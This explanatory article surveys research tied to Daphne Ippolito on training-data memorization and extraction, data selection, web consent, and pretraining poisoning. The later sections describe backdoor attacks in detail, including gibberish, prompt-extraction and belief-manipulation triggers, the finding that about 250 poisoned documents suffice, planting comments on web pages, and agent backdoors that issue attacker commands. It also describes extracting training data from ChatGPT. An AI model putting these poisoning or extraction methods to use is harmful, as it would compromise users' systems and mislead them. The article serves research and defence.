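Ippolito co-wrote two studies from 2023 that extended the findings to other systems. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered over 100 near-identical training images from the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen. More than half of those from Stable Diffusion were photographs of a recognisable person. The abstract gives a larger figure of over a thousand, which must include 1,280 tiny pictures from models that the researchers had trained themselves. Most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near duplicates in its training set, though Imagen also reproduced three images that occurred only once. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that such work depended on resources that an outsider may not have, such as known captions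 or a searchable training set.

In the other study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered over 10,000 examples of training text from ChatGPT for about $200 and estimated that spending more would yield ten times as many. ChatGPT had appeared to copy almost nothing in ordinary tests, so its post-training had hidden the memorized text without removing it. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. Their attack did not work on any other deployed model they tried.

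They also distinguish what an outsider can extract from what a tester can find by prompting a model with its own training data. By the second standard, many models had memorized about 1% of their training sets. Their sources for this include Google's report on PaLM 2.

### Copying in ordinary use

OpenAI had argued that such copying is rare unless somebody tries to cause it. Aerni, Rando, Ippolito and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), using 3,696 everyday requests for text such as stories, tutorials, reviews and letters. They searched ten terabytes of web text for passages from the models' answers and counted every character in an exact match of at least 50 characters. The share of matching characters ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing had at least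 three times as much overlap as creative writing.

Fifty characters is eight or ten words, about a quarter of the 50-token standard, so these percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Some matches were distinctive, but others were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". News articles about events before a model's training cut-off overlapped with the web almost twice as much as articles about later events, and the median overlap in human writing on similar tasks was zero. This suggests that chance and cliché don't explain all the overlap. The human average for film reviews was over 7%, mainly because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 reviews with very high overlap, 122 were copies of other reviews.

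Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the models' texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Telling Meta's Llama 3.1 models to avoid existing text cut their average share of matching text from around 16% to 6%, but models given such instructions still sometimes reproduced 600 or 700 characters at a stretch.

### Books and the law

A workshop in Honolulu in July 2023 discussed the legal questions. Ippolito is one of four equal first authors of its report, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*. Ippolito and her coauthors caution lawyers that "memorization" is a technical term. An actor memorizes a script on purpose, but training doesn't single out the passages that a model ends up memorizing. A generated picture in an artist's style counts as memorized in this sense only if it closely resembles a particular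 training image.

The workshop's participants saw risks beyond copyright. Models could leak personal details, or trade secrets when a company trains a model on its own documents. Removing a document from a trained model is harder than deleting a file from a video service, because the document's influence spreads through the whole model. The developer has to retrain the model or find and cancel that influence, and in 2023 the methods for cancelling it weren't practical for deployed systems.

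Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) later tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download to see how much of 200 books they had memorized, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could generate almost the entire text from the book's first few words. The researchers conclude that both sides in the copyright lawsuits make claims that are far too sweeping.

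*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) covers commercial systems. The selected results below show the share of each book that the researchers recovered from two of these systems.

| Book | GPT-4.1 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *1984* | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| *Frankenstein* | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| *Beloved* | 0.1% | 0% |

With *The Hobbit*, Grok 3 produced more text than the book contains, and most of it was not Tolkien's. These figures aren't upper limits for commercial models. The amount recovered also depends on the settings. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one fixed configuration gave the best result for some books but not for others. A low percentage is therefore only weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a book, though a high percentage is hard to explain without memorization.

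## How does the choice or corruption of training data change a model?

Developers have to decide how recent a model's training text should be, what to filter out and which sources to mix. In 2023 they rarely published their reasons, and many relied on habit. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, with Ippolito as last author, tested these choices one at a time. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile, after removing near-duplicates with the method from the 2021 deduplication study. They then fine-tuned the models on the same tasks, so any systematic difference in results had to come from pretraining.

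### Age, filters and sources

To study how the age of training data affects a model, the researchers trained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They tested them on five tasks based on news, Twitter posts and scientific papers, with separate data for each year. Models did best when their pretraining text came from about the same time as the test. Fine-tuning on text from the right year did not remove the disadvantage of mismatched pretraining text. Each year of mismatch in the pretraining data lowered performance by 0.41 on the study's scale, compared with 2.84 for the fine-tuning data, but old pretraining text is much more expensive to replace.

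A 2019 model predictably does badly on questions about COVID-19, but the 2022 model also did worse than older ones on tests from the Obama years. The loss was smaller when the model was newer than the test. A comparison between an old model and a new one thus depends partly on the age of the test. In much smaller models, with 20 million parameters, the average effect of pretraining age almost disappeared.

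The team also tried two kinds of filter. One removes text that a classifier scores as toxic, meaning insulting, obscene or threatening. The other, which Google had used for PaLM, removes text that doesn't resemble "high-quality" sources such as Wikipedia and books. The table shows how some of these filters changed the average score on question-answering tasks, compared with a model trained on all of C4.

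| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, light filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, heavy filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic, light filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic, heavy filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Heavy toxicity filtering made models less likely to write toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising it and at answering unrelated questions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the loss of training data may be partly responsible, but it can't be the only cause, because the heavy quality filter removed even more text and the average score still rose. Another likely reason is that toxic text often isn't low-quality. Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile, yet the quality classifier rated them highly, so a filter against toxic text also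 removes a lot of good prose. The researchers advise developers to preserve a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining and to curb toxic output later by other means.

To test the mix of sources, the team removed nine groups of text from the Pile, one at a time. Removing Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied 27% of the data, lowered the average score by 4.8%. Removing books, which supplied only 7%, lowered it by 2.7%. Specialised sources mattered less than one might expect. Scores on academic questions rose by 2.2% without the academic papers and fell by 5.9% without Common Crawl, perhaps because the general web covers much of the same material. Biomedical questions were an exception, as scores on them fell by 5.8% without biomedical papers.

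Longpre and colleagues recommend using as many sources as possible and putting more effort into books and varied web text. Each result comes from a single training run, because repeating the runs would have cost too much, so differences of a few tenths of a per cent are too small to rely on. The datasets were only in English, and all the models had extra training for their test tasks, which chatbot users don't provide.

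### Permission and AI-written text

Varied, recent web text is useful only if developers can get it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined 14,000 web domains whose text had gone into C4 and two other large training sets. Ippolito was one of eight advisers to the project. The team tracked two ways a site can refuse permission. Its robots.txt file can list the parts of the site that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should not visit, and its terms of service can forbid crawling or the use of its content for AI.

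By April 2024, sites that barred at least one major AI-related crawler from all their pages accounted for over 5% of the text in C4, up from about 1% in mid-2023. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, the share was over 28%. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

These figures measure what site owners wanted more than what developers lost. The law doesn't require crawlers to obey robots.txt, and most crawlers ignore terms of service. A site counts as restricted even if it bars only one company. In C4's main sources, 25.9% of the text came from sites that barred OpenAI, 9.8% from sites that barred Google's AI crawler and 4.1% from sites that barred Meta's. The change was largest in news. Across the main sources of all three datasets, nearly 45% of the text from news sites was restricted, up from 3% a year earlier. A developer who respected these wishes would collect less news and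 relatively more text from shops and organisations. Given the results on data age, a model trained on that text would probably do worse on recent events.

Ippolito had raised another problem with web text in December 2022, when she told Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, that good text guaranteed to be free of AI output would become harder and harder to find. She also asked whether developers need to train on "the entirety of the internet" or could select the high-quality parts. The *Pretrainer's Guide* later gave some support to selection, since its quality filter improved most scores. But a quality filter doesn't check whether a person wrote the text, and the detectors that Ippolito and others tested for RAID were too easy to evade to guarantee that a whole crawl was human-written.

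### Poisoning before post-training

People can also put text on the web to poison a model's training data. Earlier studies had mostly planted text in post-training data, which companies usually select and check themselves. Outsiders can tamper with pretraining data far more easily, but post-training might undo the effects.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data last through post-training. Ippolito supervised the work with Carlini and Tramèr, and it appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. The team trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from the open dataset Dolma. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the tokens. Each model then went through clean post-training, where it learned first to imitate good answers and then, from pairs of answers, to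 prefer the better one. The team counted an effect as persistent if they could still measure it after both steps by comparing the poisoned models with unpoisoned ones.

They tested four aims, each in a separate model. Belief manipulation affected anyone who asked about the topic. The other three used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the request contains a particular string of characters, called the trigger.

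| Aim | What the team measured | Did it persist? |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: the model writes gibberish | Share of answers that another language model found very improbable | Yes |
| Context extraction: the model repeats its private instructions | Share of the instructions revealed in the best of ten attempts | Yes |
| Belief manipulation: the model favours a product or a false fact | Whether it gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative | Yes |
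| Jailbreaking: the model obeys harmful requests | Share of answers that a safety classifier marked as unsafe | No |

The denial-of-service attack worked best. Some models wrote gibberish every time the trigger was present, but otherwise their output looked the same as that of clean models. In the extraction test, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their instructions than clean models did under an attack written by hand. One model with planted beliefs wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both.

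The jailbreaking attack did not make poisoned models consistently less safe than clean ones, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor. In an earlier study of "sleeper agents" by Evan Hubinger and others, backdoors survived safety training, but that team had planted them by fine-tuning after pretraining. The attack's failure is only limited reassurance. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often into repetitive nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with so little training may have been unable to learn a pattern as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful request, so a more capable model might learn it.

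The team then repeated the denial-of-service test with less poison. The effect was still clear at 0.001% of the training data.

### Percentages and fixed numbers

For a corpus of one trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens and 0.001% is 10 million. At 1,680 tokens per document, that is roughly 600,000 and 6,000 documents. If an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the corpus, larger training sets would offer some protection, because the attacker's work would grow with the corpus.

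Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs doesn't grow in proportion to the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They generally gave larger models more text, as developers do, whereas Zhang and colleagues had given every model the same amount. For the denial-of-service aim used in the earlier study, about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not.

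The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the two percentages. The team used the training sets in the first two rows. The last row is only a calculation, since they did not test a corpus that large.

| Size of corpus | 0.1% of it | 0.001% of it | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 12 million | 120,000 | 0.0035% |
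| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 2.6 million | 0.00016% |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1 billion | 10 million | 0.000042% |

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, it takes no more work against a large model than against a small one. It may even be easier, because a larger corpus draws on more websites where an attacker can plant text. Defenders, however, must find the same few documents among many more.

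The result has important limits. Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether pretraining backdoors survived post-training. They also tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage, but this backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. The team also poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. The count again mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Getting a model to obey harmful requests, which had failed in pretraining, therefore worked in fine-tuning, but few outsiders can reach the data used at that stage.

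### From a web page to a training set

All these experiments began with the poison already in the training data. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could put it there, because an earlier study had estimated that outsiders could tamper with 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open model, so tampering could affect about 0.27% of that data. The argument is weaker for newer training sets such as Dolma 3, a successor to Dolma, in which Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents.

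Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked instead at comments on ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on a page would reach a finished training set:

chance of inclusion = (page has comments) × (comment survives text extraction) × (page survives filtering)

= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The filters remove nearly everything, but the web is so large that 0.13% of its pages is still more than the whole Wikipedia portion of Dolma 3. By this estimate, an attacker who needed 250 documents would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They simulated the process without posting on real websites, so they did not measure how many comments moderators or spam protection would have blocked. They also used only one set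 of filters. The true chance of success could well be lower for many sites.

Some opponents of AI already run tools that serve poisoned text to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces text from these tools into Common Crawl and a released training set. In the online discussions it covers, people in 11 threads predicted that the text would get through, while people in 16 expected filters to remove it.

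Even text that gets through may have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean post-training reduced the difference to 2.6 points. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the difference after post-training was still 7.4 points.

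### Agents and larger models

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to use poisoned training data to make agents, models that act on a computer as well as write text, run a command of the attacker's choice. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then turned the models into agents with clean post-training. They found that larger models retained more of the poison's effect. Four of Ippolito's earlier co-authors worked on the paper, Carlini as an author and Jagielski, Rando and Yiming Zhang as authors and advisers.

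When the trigger could occur in an ordinary request, the test measured how often the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. It did so for 13.1% of test requests with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 92.7% with a 4-billion-parameter model. When the trigger was rare and an attacker would have to place it where the agent would encounter it, the rate was only 10.5% with the largest model.

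It is hard to draw a general rule about model size from these studies. Graf and colleagues measured a mild preference, Hu and colleagues measured a specific action tied to a trigger, and the post-training differed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction but found no clear pattern for their other aims. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model as large as those the leading companies sell.

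The agent study also suggests that 250 documents are not always enough. In one run with the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 500,000 tokens, or 0.0005% of the training data. That was slightly more than Souly and colleagues had needed for gibberish, but the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests. A more complicated behaviour apparently takes more poison, though even a rare success could be serious if the command gave someone control of a user's computer.

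### Defences

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger. Public rankings can also mislead. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which Ippolito co-wrote, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) both found that dishonest votes can change a model's rank.

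Filtering training data helps against some kinds of poison. Gibberish is statistically unusual, so a filter may catch it, but a false claim about a product looks like any other sentence. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Removing duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived. The team recommends treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post, and comparing versions of a page over time. Websites can help by requiring users to log in and limiting how often they post.

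Another option is further training on clean data, which weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that mixing clean text into poisoned fine-tuning data can also weaken an attack, if the defender has enough trusted text. Hu and colleagues have more confidence in controlling what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before it can do harm, so a developer can screen commands, run them in an isolated environment or ask a person to approve the risky ones. These controls wouldn't help with planted beliefs, which cause harm through ordinary answers.

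Zhang and colleagues also proposed that developers put harmless backdoors into their own large training runs and check later which ones survive. This would test persistence at a scale that university researchers can't afford. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, took up the idea by including 50 harmless test conversations in the pretraining data, each twice, to find out whether such rare examples still have an effect after post-training.
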